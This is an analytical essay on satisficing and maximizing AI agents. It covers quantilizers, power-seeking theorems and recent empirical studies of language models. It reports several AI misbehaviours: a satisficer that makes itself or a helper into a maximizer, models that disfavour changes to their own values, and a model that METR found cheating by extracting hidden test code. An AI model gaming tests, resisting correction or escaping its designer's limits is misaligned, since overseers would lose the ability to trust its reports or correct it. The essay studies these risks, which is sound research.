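One reader, BruceyB, described a case where a satisficer has reason to turn itself into a maximizer. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Before the toss, her expected total is therefore 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. She rewrites herself as a maximizer because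 she would then refuse the nine and get ten, which raises her expected total to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.

Sally could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy in advance and sticking to it, but it would have to be the maximizer's strategy, because nine is the best average anyone could get from this game. With a target of 8.5, she could have stayed as she was. The example therefore supports Armstrong when the target is close to the best the agent can achieve, but gives much less reason to expect the change when the target is easy.

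An agent forbidden to change its own code could still build a separate maximizer to help it. Another commenter thought this was the more serious problem, because the helper might keep going after the satisficer had met its goal. To forbid this too, the designer would have to define "a maximizer or something similar" well enough to cover every program, company or machine the agent might set up. Armstrong called writing such a rule "very tricky".

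A threshold satisficer with a target of nine expected paperclips would also accept a gamble with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the average is ten, though it would almost certainly end up with none. The designer could require that the expected number never fall below nine afterwards. But a reply under Armstrong's post pointed out that the agent might then blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the target, since its estimate can't fall if it receives no more information.

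### Never quite certain

Capping the value of each outcome, so that a billion paperclips count the same as ten, removes the appeal of the gamble, because a tiny chance of an enormous number is then worth almost nothing. But an agent that maximizes the capped value still gains from every increase in its certainty of reaching the cap.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined an AI with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. He noted that it could always give some small probability to having miscounted, or to its memories of making the paperclips being false, so continuing to act would always have a higher expected utility than stopping. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, has a version with only ten paperclips. Bostrom called the general problem "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most available resources into equipment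 for pursuing its goal, at human expense.

Suppose an agent cares only about having ten paperclips and is 99% sure that it has them, and each recount removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt. One recount raises its confidence to 99.9%, and four raise it to 99.9999%. The fourth adds only 0.000009 to its expected utility, but the agent still has a reason to do it. Eventually it might want better cameras, then a guarded building for the paperclips, then a second building in case something happened to the first.

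A penalty for effort would limit the recounting. If each recount carried a penalty of 0.001 on the same scale, the agent would do the first, which gains 0.009, and skip the second, which gains 0.0009. Stigler's car buyer follows the same rule, stopping when another visit would save less than it costs. This works only if the designer has set a penalty for using up anything the agent might use, including things that belong to other people. A designer who could do that reliably would have solved much of the problem of giving an ordinary maximizer a safe goal.

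A threshold satisficer would not have this problem, because it could accept 99% and stop. Bostrom's argument therefore applies to an agent that won't stop, whereas Armstrong's applies to one that will stop but has no reason to avoid drastic plans.

### Retargetability

Alexander Turner's 2021 theorem, which Thorstad criticized with his Dreamland example, covered only agents that choose optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended it to many other kinds of agent, including satisficers. They argued that what matters is whether changing an agent's settings can redirect it, not whether it chooses optimally.

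Their settings are usually the values that the agent gives to outcomes. A decision procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes, *A*, to another, *B*, if for every setting that makes it favour *A*, swapping some of the values makes it favour *B*. Suppose there are *n* ways to do the swapping, and they always lead to different settings. Then, among all the rearrangements of any given setting,

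$$\#\{\text{settings that favour } B\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\text{settings that favour } A\}$$

Turner and Tadepalli explained this with the video game Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. Here *A* contains only death and *B* contains the two fruits. Suppose the agent values one outcome at 10, one at 5 and one at 0. For every arrangement that makes death best, swapping death's value with the cherry's or with the apple's gives an arrangement that makes a fruit best. So at least twice as many arrangements favour survival as favour death. Turner and Tadepalli call this power-seeking because a dead character has no further options.

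They define a satisficer as an agent that picks at random among all the options above a threshold. The table below uses their threshold of 3 and adds two versions of Simon's satisficer, which take the first option they examine that is worth at least 3. Each row covers two of the six arrangements, which differ only in that the fruits' values are swapped.

| Value of death | Values of the two fruits | Maximizer survives | Random pick above the threshold survives | Simon's satisficer survives if it examines the fruits first | Simon's satisficer survives if it examines death first |
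|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 5 | Always | Always | Always | Always |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | Always | Half the time | Always | Never |
| 10 | 5 and 0 | Never | Half the time | Always | Never |
| Average | | 67% | 67% | 100% | 33% |

In Turner and Tadepalli's example, an agent faces three outcomes, two in which it survives and one in which it dies. On average, a satisficer survives as often as a maximizer, and so does an agent that picks an outcome at random, or even one that tries to get the worst outcome. The tendency to survive comes from there being more outcomes in which the agent lives, which satisficing does not change. Turner and Tadepalli proved similar results for an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them. Their general theorem covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options.

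Thorstad's objections to the 2021 theorem, about shuffled values and the counting of outcomes, apply to this one too. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledged that they hadn't proved that people will build power-seeking AI. They said their results wouldn't be worrying if an AI shared human interests, or if nobody could retarget its decisions. Choosing to stay alive in a maze is also much less extreme than carrying out a drastic plan. The theorem refutes the idea that accepting "good enough" removes a satisficer's bias towards keeping options open, but it gives little information about how strong that bias will be in any real agent.

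Turner and Tadepalli also gave an explanation, which they called speculative, of why the problem might grow. They considered *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old adventure game in which the player has to escape a dangerous room and explore a temple. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never gets out of the first room, so its trainers can't direct it to anything outside by changing the rewards. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better, so trainers can direct it to many more places. Turner and Tadepalli expect more impressive training methods to be more retargetable in general, because being useful for many purposes is part of what makes a method impressive. If so, weak agents seem safe mainly because they can't learn the long sequences of actions needed to seek power.

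### Which plan comes first

Simon's satisficer falls outside the general theorem because its choice depends on the order in which it examines the options as well as on their values. In the Pac-Man example, it always survives if it examines the fruits first, but only a third of the time if it examines death first. Simon did not explain that order, and it may determine whether a powerful AI is safe.

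As the table of paperclip plans shows, a satisficer's behaviour depends on the order in which it considers plans. If the first plan Simon's satisficer thinks of is "make ten and stop", it carries that out. It never considers building a machine that makes as many as possible, so it doesn't matter that, as Armstrong points out, this plan would also pass the threshold. But some planning programs find the best plan they can and only then check it against the threshold. These programs find the maximizer's plan first and carry it out because it passes, so they behave like maximizers.

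Suppose instead that the agent draws plans at random from a source that proposes them about as often as a sensible person would, so common plans turn up often and strange ones rarely. The agent takes the first plan that is good enough. If one plan in five is good enough, it will look at five on average. Each look is another chance for a strange plan to come up, so a plan that a sensible person would propose one time in a million has at most a five-in-a-million chance of being chosen.

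This links moderation to how much computation the search takes. If the designer raises the standard so that only one plan in 10,000 passes, the agent looks at 10,000 plans on average, and its chance of choosing the strange plan rises to as much as 1%. Cheaper computation adds no danger unless somebody uses it to raise the standard, but Simon's principle that standards rise when good options are easy to find suggests that somebody would.

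### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, had proposed an agent, called a quantilizer, that does deliberately what Simon's satisficer does in that example. The abstract of her paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes a maximizer whose task is to make money on the stock market, without regard to whether it causes a crash, because its utility function omits something its operators care about.

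A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution, *D*, over the actions that a trusted source, such as a competent human trader, might take. It ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. It imitates the trader when *q* = 1 and becomes a maximizer over everything the trader might do as *q* approaches zero.

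A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 chooses among the best 1% of trusted actions. It can't choose any one action more than 100 times as often as the trader would, because it only spreads the other 99% of the probability over the actions it has kept. If *Q(a)* is the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, and *c(a)* is the harm the action does, which is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

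The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the trader's. This bound holds even if nobody knows what *c* is or writes it down, so it covers harms that the designer never thought of. That is the design's great attraction, and neither kind of satisficer in Armstrong's and Bostrom's arguments has a comparable bound.

Suppose one in every million of the trader's possible plans would crash the market, and that this plan also ranks highest for profit.

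| Fraction *q* | Quantilizer's chance of choosing the crash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | Certain |

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, describes quantilization as appealing but probably not enough. It compares *q* to a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it, but turning it also raises the risk of a failure that may come suddenly. A company that has run a quantilizer at *q* = 0.01 for a year without trouble will be tempted to try 0.001.

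*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives a reason to expect that *q* will be hard to set. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimize for it hard enough. The paper argues that developers can neither express exactly what they want nor train a system to pursue exactly what they expressed, so some gap between the intended goal and the pursued one is inevitable. Despite this gap, more optimization helps up to some point, after which it does harm. The paper concludes that nobody can locate that point in advance, so general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. A quantilizer provides one, but the argument also implies that nobody can tell which value of *q* is right. The safest response is to choose a *q* that is clearly too large and accept a less useful agent.

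The bound also applies only to a single choice. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and the trader has one chance in 10,000 of taking each, so one in a trillion of taking all three. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 that chooses afresh at each step could have one chance in 100 of taking each action, and one in a million of taking all three. That is a million times the trader's risk, not the 100 times a reader might expect from the single-choice bound. The designer can avoid this by having the agent choose a whole plan at once, but the number of possible plans grows very quickly with their length.

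*Embedded Agency* raises two further objections. First, it isn't clear where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of human traders show what people did in the circumstances they faced, and an action that was harmless from one trader might not be harmless from a million copies of an AI. Second, a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds a new agent. The bound partly answers the second objection, because if the trusted people almost never build maximizers, a quantilizer that imitates them won't be much more likely to build one. This doesn't help if the trusted people are AI researchers, whose work is to build new agents.

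The bound has been proved, but quantilizers have had little testing. Researchers have tried the method in small simulated tasks, including a pinball game, where it did better than the alternatives they compared it with. The *Quantilization* entry on LessWrong, a forum where researchers discuss AI safety, describes it as "more of a theoretical tool" than a design that engineers could practically build. In an online discussion of risk-averse AI hosted by Forethought, one participant thought that how to train a quantilizer was still an open problem. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) adapts the idea to agents that learn from rewards that may be wrong. Someone has to give these agents a threshold, and the paper lists as an open question when an agent could adjust the threshold itself as it gained experience.

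### A ceiling as well as a floor

Armstrong's satisficer can meet its standard by building a maximizer because the standard sets a minimum but no maximum. One reader of his 2011 post suggested an agent that wanted an expected total of more than 8 and fewer than 11 paperclips. If this agent built a maximizer, the expected total would exceed 11 and the agent would fail. Armstrong's 2017 post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, considers agents of this kind, for which more expected utility is good only up to a point. The simplest is a satisficer with both a lower and an upper bound. Its own goal gives it a reason not to become a maximizer, so its designer needn't add a separate rule against it.

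The argument is sound, but it applies only to the average. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips gives an average of ten, which is within the bounds. Similarly, an agent that must keep a room at an average of 20°C could toss a coin each morning and set it to 0°C or 40°C. An upper limit can also give an agent new motives. If the count includes paperclips that other people make, an agent trying to keep the total below 11 has a reason to close the paperclip factories.

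An aspiration-based agent generalizes the idea to several quantities. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent whose instructions are a set of acceptable averages. In its example, a shopper should bring home ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. Nobody has to specify how many apples an orange is worth, or the value of a saved euro. Simon's job-seeker uses a similar method, with a separate minimum for salary, climate and prestige.

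The agent needs a complete model of its situation, including the probability of each result of each action. Before starting, it calculates the average totals that each of a few reference policies, or fixed ways of behaving, would produce from every state. It can reach any point between those totals by mixing the policies. At each step, it considers a handful of actions and gives each one its own target, as close to the overall target as that action allows. It then picks among them at random, with probabilities that keep the average at the overall target. When it sees the result, it works out a new target for the state it has reached.

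Suppose an agent has to bring home ten pieces of fruit, and it can go either to a stall that has eight left or to a wholesaler that won't sell fewer than twelve. It sets a target of 8 for the stall and 12 for the wholesaler, then tosses a coin to choose between them. It brings home ten pieces on average but never exactly ten. This hardly matters for fruit, but it could matter a great deal for a dose of medicine.

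Dima and colleagues proved that their algorithm always meets its target on average if its model is right, the number of possible states is finite and the agent can never return to a state it has left. Calculating each reference policy takes work proportional to the number of possible transitions between states, much less than listing every possible way of behaving would take. But in any open-ended task, such as managing a warehouse, there are too many transitions to list.

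The guarantee covers how much the agent achieves but doesn't restrict its methods, so the agent could bring home the fruit in many ways, including by robbing the stall. Dima and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because an agent that doesn't have to find the single best policy can choose among many acceptable ones, and designers can steer that choice towards cautious behaviour. They discuss several criteria for doing so, which they call heuristic.

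Such criteria are easy to get wrong. Suppose an agent has ten days to pick 20 apples and can pick at most five a day. If a rule tells it to do as little as possible each day while keeping the goal within reach, it will do nothing for six days and then have to pick five apples on each of the last four. The rule would cause the extreme actions it was meant to prevent, and the agent would miss its goal if rain stopped it from picking on any of those four days. Caution at each step therefore doesn't ensure a cautious plan, and assessing the whole plan takes more computation.

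### While the target is out of reach

All of these designs are mildest when the agent can easily meet its standard. If all its options fall short, a satisficer has no reason to stop, and several readers of Armstrong's post noted that it might then act like a maximizer.

An agent with a good-enough goal may take more risks than a maximizer would. Suppose a bird can feed at a patch that reliably yields eight seeds or at one that yields nothing half the time and sixteen seeds the other half, so that both average eight. If the bird needs six seeds to survive the night, it is safe at the reliable patch and has a 50% chance of dying at the other. If it needs ten, it will die at the reliable patch and has a 50% chance of surviving at the other. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) cites foraging studies in which animals tend to prefer variable food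 sources when their expected intake is too low and reliable ones when it is sufficient.

They studied a simple learning rule that behaves in a similar way. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown chances of paying out, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. It gives each option *i* a score:

$$I_i = \rho_i\,(\bar r_i - S)$$

Here *ρ*ᵢ is the share of the agent's tries that went to option *i*, *r̄*ᵢ is its average payout so far, and *S* is the aspiration level. The agent chooses the option with the highest score. Suppose it has tried option X 80 times, with an average payout of 0.6, and option Y 20 times, with an average of 0.3.

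| Aspiration level | Score of X | Score of Y | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × −0.2 = −0.04 | X |
| 0.9 | 0.8 × −0.3 = −0.24 | 0.2 × −0.6 = −0.12 | Y |

With the lower aspiration level, the agent settles on X. With the higher one, it chooses Y, even though Y has yielded half as much on average, because it has tried Y less often and so gives less weight to Y's shortfall. If the averages are accurate, the agent will keep dividing its tries so that the two scores stay about equal, which means choosing the worse option a third of the time forever.

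Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options and set the aspiration level at 1, which only an option that always paid out could meet. The agent never settled, and its losses compared with always choosing the best option grew steadily. A version that lowered its aspiration level as evidence came in lost less. This supports Simon's principle of the moving standard in a setting where each try uses few resources and none does lasting harm. Shinriki and colleagues also point out that if the aspiration level lies between the payouts of the best and second-best options, only the best option passes, so satisficing is the same as maximizing.

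When more is at stake, restless exploration could be dangerous. An AI that has to meet a sales target it can't reach by ordinary means would keep turning to methods it had tried less, including some that others might have avoided for good reason. An agent allowed to lower its own target avoids this, but its employer may not want an agent that can excuse itself from difficult work. If only the employer can lower the target, the agent has a reason to ask for a lower one, but whether it asks or starts improvising depends on how its designers have built or trained it.

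The other designs handle an unreachable target better. A quantilizer has no target. If all the trusted actions are poor, it picks one of the better ones, and its bound still holds. Before it acts, Dima and colleagues' agent can work out from its model whether its target is feasible. If it isn't, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the designer can have the agent report this without acting. An agent without a reliable model may learn that its target is infeasible only after it has started acting.

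## What trained AI systems have been observed to do

Unlike the designers of quantilizers and aspiration-based agents, developers of large language models don't specify a stopping rule. They train the model on an enormous amount of text and then reward it for good answers and completed tasks, so researchers have to observe its behavior to find out whether it satisfices, maximizes or does neither. Since early 2025, several groups have studied how consistently models choose, how hard they work, how they fail, and whether they stay within a task's limits.

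### Choices that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for the kind of consistency that expected utility theory requires. They collected 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it preferred, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". They also asked with the options reversed, since models sometimes favour whichever comes first.

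A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. The researchers therefore gave each outcome an average value *μ* and a spread *σ*, and looked for the numbers that best fitted the model's choices under this rule:

$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

*Φ* is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5 and about 76% of the time when both are 1.

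These numbers predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, like those of the agent that kept paying to swap its tickets. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in one of every four sets of three outcomes. The researchers estimated that the largest models had them in fewer than one set in a hundred. Larger models valued gambles more nearly at their expected utility, as the theory requires. This held when a model had to supply the probabilities itself, as when the researchers compared its value for a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with its values for victories by particular candidates.

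These results are the best evidence that training moves language models towards the textbook maximizer, at least in what they say they prefer. They also count against one kind of satisficing. Simon's satisficer should have no preference between two satisfactory outcomes, whereas larger models had firmer preferences across all sorts of pairs. But the researchers showed the model both options every time, so the experiment doesn't test how a model searches for options or when it stops.

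In another experiment, Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a given country. They fitted a logarithmic curve to the choices for each good, and it often matched them very well. On such a curve, going from 10 lives to 100 adds as much value as going from 100 to 1,000. Each extra life adds less value than the one before, but a model with these preferences would always prefer more. This is only weak evidence about whether models ever have enough of a good, because the researchers used the curves to compare one good with another and weren't looking for a point where the value levels off.

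Researchers also asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether each model named the option it valued most. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. This test is closer to real choice because the model has to come up with the options itself. However, the score treats a second favourite and a terrible choice alike, so it can't distinguish a model that settles for a good option from one that answers carelessly.

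Some of the preferences resemble the drives that Omohundro predicted. Larger models placed less value on futures in which their own preferences had changed, especially when the change reversed a strong preference. Models of every size moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, but the larger ones tended to be strongly averse to coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues cautioned that their results don't show that models actively resist changes to their values. A model may express a preference for a future in its answers without acting to bring that future about.

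### Offering models what they prefer

People usually work harder for a prize they want. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the procedure from *Utility Engineering* on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, with questions about political policies and about saving lives across different religions, countries and animal species. The fitted rankings predicted new choices with 94% accuracy on average, so these models had consistent preferences too.

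They then had each model write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The instructions said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its own ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three other AI models, which were not told about the prizes, saw each pair in both orders and judged which piece was better. The researchers compared 8,400 pairs this way and ran the same contest with other differences between the two instructions.

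| Difference between the two instructions | Share of decided contests won by the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Prize the model ranks high, against one it ranks low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea to work hard, against no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful prize, against no prize | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Offering the models a prize they preferred made no detectable difference to their work. The prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a contest with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either, at least on the essays. The models could do better, though, because a plea to work hard improved the result in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task.

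Perhaps the models didn't believe that a sponsor would pay. They wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, which is some evidence against this explanation. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and that training could produce the effect without any belief about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman also couldn't afford to test the most advanced models, and their judges were AI models, although the winning pieces in the hard-work contests differed measurably, for example by being longer and using rarer words.

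Both studies may be right. A model can rank outcomes very consistently when asked to compare them, but not use that ranking when deciding how much care to take over an essay. If so, the consistency that *Utility Engineering* measured is a poor guide to whether a model will act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman describe related work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

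The result also bears on when models stop improving their work. One possible explanation, which Zhou and Ackerman don't propose, is that a model writes to a standard it has learned for the kind of document requested, and a plea to work hard raises that standard. This would be satisficing, with an aspiration level that the user's wording sets. Another possibility is that the model has no standard, and the plea just makes it imitate a more diligent writer. The two can't be distinguished by comparing finished essays, which don't show whether the model considered a better version and decided it wasn't worth the effort.

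### Judging how coherent a mind is

In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein noted that people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, pursue inconsistent goals and constantly undermine themselves. He suspected that smarter machines would do the same, whereas fears about strong optimization usually involve an AI that competently pursues the wrong goal.

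To test the idea, he recruited 14 volunteers who all had or were working towards doctorates, mostly in neuroscience or machine learning. Four drew up a list of 60 people, organisms, organizations and AI models. Five then ranked everything on the list by intelligence, and another six ranked it by coherence, meaning roughly how well a single fixed goal explained its behaviour. Within each category, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence.

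The raters agreed well about intelligence but very poorly about coherence, which suggests that they understood the coherence question differently. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and noted that it could mislead. For example, a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone and only look less so because people understand fewer of its actions.

He also argued that the theory would be only partly reassuring even if it were true, because a much less coherent system can still be the stronger optimizer if it is capable enough. An entity's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with a capability of 10 that applies 90% of it towards its goal has an effective capability of 9, while a system with a capability of 100 that wastes 70% of it has an effective capability of 30.

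### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), which Sohl-Dickstein co-wrote, later replaced the raters' opinions with a measurement. The researchers gave a model the same question at least 30 times and checked whether it made the same mistake each time. Two of the five, including Sohl-Dickstein, worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the work began in the company's fellowship programme.

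They split a model's error into bias, which is the part that repeats, and variance, which is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A is correct, and each answer is represented by a list, with (1, 0, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 0, 0) for B and so on. If the model answers A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, its average answer is (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2). The squared distance from that average to the correct answer is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.48, which is the squared bias. Each wrong answer is at a squared distance of 2 from the correct one, so with 60% of answers wrong the total error is 1.2. The remaining 0.72 is variance, and the error incoherence is variance's share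 of the total error, 0.72/1.2, or 60%.

| Model's answers over many attempts | Correct | Squared bias | Variance | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0% | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A 40%, B 60% | 40% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A 40%, and B, C and D 20% each | 40% | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A 90%, B 10% | 90% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The two models in the middle are equally accurate, but one keeps returning to the same mistake, as a system with a mistaken belief or the wrong goal might. The last model is nearly always right, yet it has the highest error incoherence. (The main results use a version of the measure based on logarithms, but the researchers found similar patterns with the squared version.)

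The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. The tasks included difficult science questions, a general-knowledge exam, fixing bugs in real software, and questions about the models' attitudes to topics such as their own survival. On every task, errors varied more when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

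Harder questions take longer and also produce less consistent errors, so difficulty could explain the link between long reasoning and inconsistency. The researchers partly controlled for this by dividing each model's attempts at the same question into a longer half and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer half were substantially less consistent. When the researchers allowed models more reasoning through the official settings, accuracy improved and errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong, though the experiment doesn't show this.

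Averaging several attempts also made errors more consistent. With o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias didn't change. If the model in the table that scored 60% averaged eight attempts, its variance would fall from 0.72 to 0.09 and its error incoherence to about 16%. An agent that sends emails or spends money can't average its actions this way, because it can't undo them and try again.

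### Does size make errors more consistent?

If capable models were becoming coherent optimizers of some goal, their remaining errors should become more consistent as they grew. Hägele and colleagues found mixed results when they compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the general-knowledge exam. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, although the researchers described that trend as noisy.

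The researchers also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Each network was trained on many examples to predict the next step, then took its own steps from a new starting point. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but bias fell faster with size than variance did. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

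Results about model size are hard to interpret because error incoherence can rise or fall as a model becomes more accurate, even if its goals don't change. If a model's only mistake on a question is one particular wrong answer, its error incoherence on that question equals its accuracy, as two rows of the table show. Greater accuracy alone therefore raises the score. Over a whole exam, the score can also fall, because the remaining errors may come from a few questions that the model always gets wrong.

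### Criticism of the word "incoherence"

A critic made a similar objection in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, posted on the forum LessWrong soon after the paper appeared. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled and can't pursue a goal. By the paper's definition, a superhuman system that almost never failed would be extremely incoherent if its rare failures were random, while a broken program that gave the same answer to everything would be perfectly coherent. The critic saw no reason to find the superhuman system's kind of incoherence reassuring.

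The critic also thought that the paper exaggerated its results on size, since larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models' in most comparisons. In tests of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. The critic rejected the experiment with the imitation optimizers as evidence about goals, because the smaller networks missed the target through lack of ability, not because they were aiming at a different one.

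Part of the dispute was theoretical. Hägele and colleagues had argued that a language model is a dynamical system, a system whose state changes step by step according to fixed rules, and that almost no such systems are optimizers. The critic had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, write the rebuttal. It replied that almost no dynamical systems write grammatical English either, yet language models do, because developers train them to. Developers are also trying hard to train systems that pursue long tasks reliably. I think this reply is correct, and it removes any reason to expect inconsistency by default, but it does not dispute the measurements.

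Another reader pointed out that the best strategy is sometimes random. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and a measure based on consistency might score this as confusion. This isn't a problem for questions with one correct answer, but it would be if researchers extended the measure to negotiation or open-ended planning.

The most interesting defence came from a commenter who argued that the consistency of an agent's failures should tell us something about its goals. An agent that planned well but had the wrong goal would know the best action for that goal and usually take it, so its failures would look alike. This happened with a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right when its trainers wanted it to reach a coin. If a model's failures mostly vary, that is some evidence that it isn't capably pursuing a wrong goal, though the commenter thought this evidence extremely weak.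 It is weaker still for a model that conceals its aims, because such a model would behave well on a test and show no consistent error.

One of the researchers accepted part of the criticism. He or she conceded that "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested the name "cross-sample error-consistency", and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for advanced AI. Hägele and colleagues now use "error incoherence" in their summary of the work and describe its relationship with a model's intelligence as inconsistent. They still think future accidents may come more from confusion than from determined pursuit of the wrong goal, as when an AI running a nuclear power station gets distracted by French poetry. They also say they can measure errors only where the right answer is clear, which excludes hidden goals.

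The study's finding about long reasoning bears on how reliably a model reaches a result, which is part of its effect on the world. A strong optimizer has to reach its target from many starting points, and the models of 2025 often reached different results from the same starting point. But the study doesn't show how far a model would go to reach a target, or whether it would stop once it got there.

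### Keeping a quantity at its target

A more direct way to test satisficing is to give a model a target and check whether the model keeps to it. Pihlakas and a co-author (2025) questioned the common assumption that language models are safe from runaway optimization because they only predict the next word. Their BioBlue tests put language models in charge of simple simulated systems for many steps. In some tests, a model had to hold one or several quantities steady, as a body regulates its temperature. In others, it had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, or balance goals that had no upper limit.

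The model received a written score after each step. Where a quantity had a target, the score was highest at the target and fell on either side of it. The models usually started well, but some runs then went wrong in recognizable ways, long before the model reached the limit of the text it could take in. For example, a model that had been balancing two goals might start to increase one without limit and neglect the other.

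This is one of the few observations of a model seeking more when it already had enough, and it contradicts the idea that a good-enough target keeps an agent moderate. But the failures don't much resemble Armstrong's satisficer, which reasons that a maximizer would also meet its target. The models had apparently understood the target and kept to it for a while. They seem more likely to have drifted into a repetitive habit than to have deliberately changed plans, since some runs showed models copying their own earlier behaviour. The simulations were also very simple, and developers have since replaced the 2025 models.

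The result shows why a single measure of coherence can mislead. Suppose a model maximizes food in five runs out of ten and water in the other five. On average it has balanced the two, and a measure that compares runs would find its errors highly inconsistent, even though it pursued a single goal within each run. In a reply to critics, a researcher on *The Hot Mess of AI* acknowledged that the study didn't examine whether errors within one run resemble each other.

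### Passing a test by other means

A system can also treat its goal as a pass-or-fail test and still go beyond what its user wanted, by passing in a way nobody intended. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, met this problem when it tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the estimated length of software task that a model completes successfully half the time, where length is how long the task takes skilled people.

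METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a method the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed details of the hidden tests. The measured time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated these attempts.

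| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside METR's reliable range |

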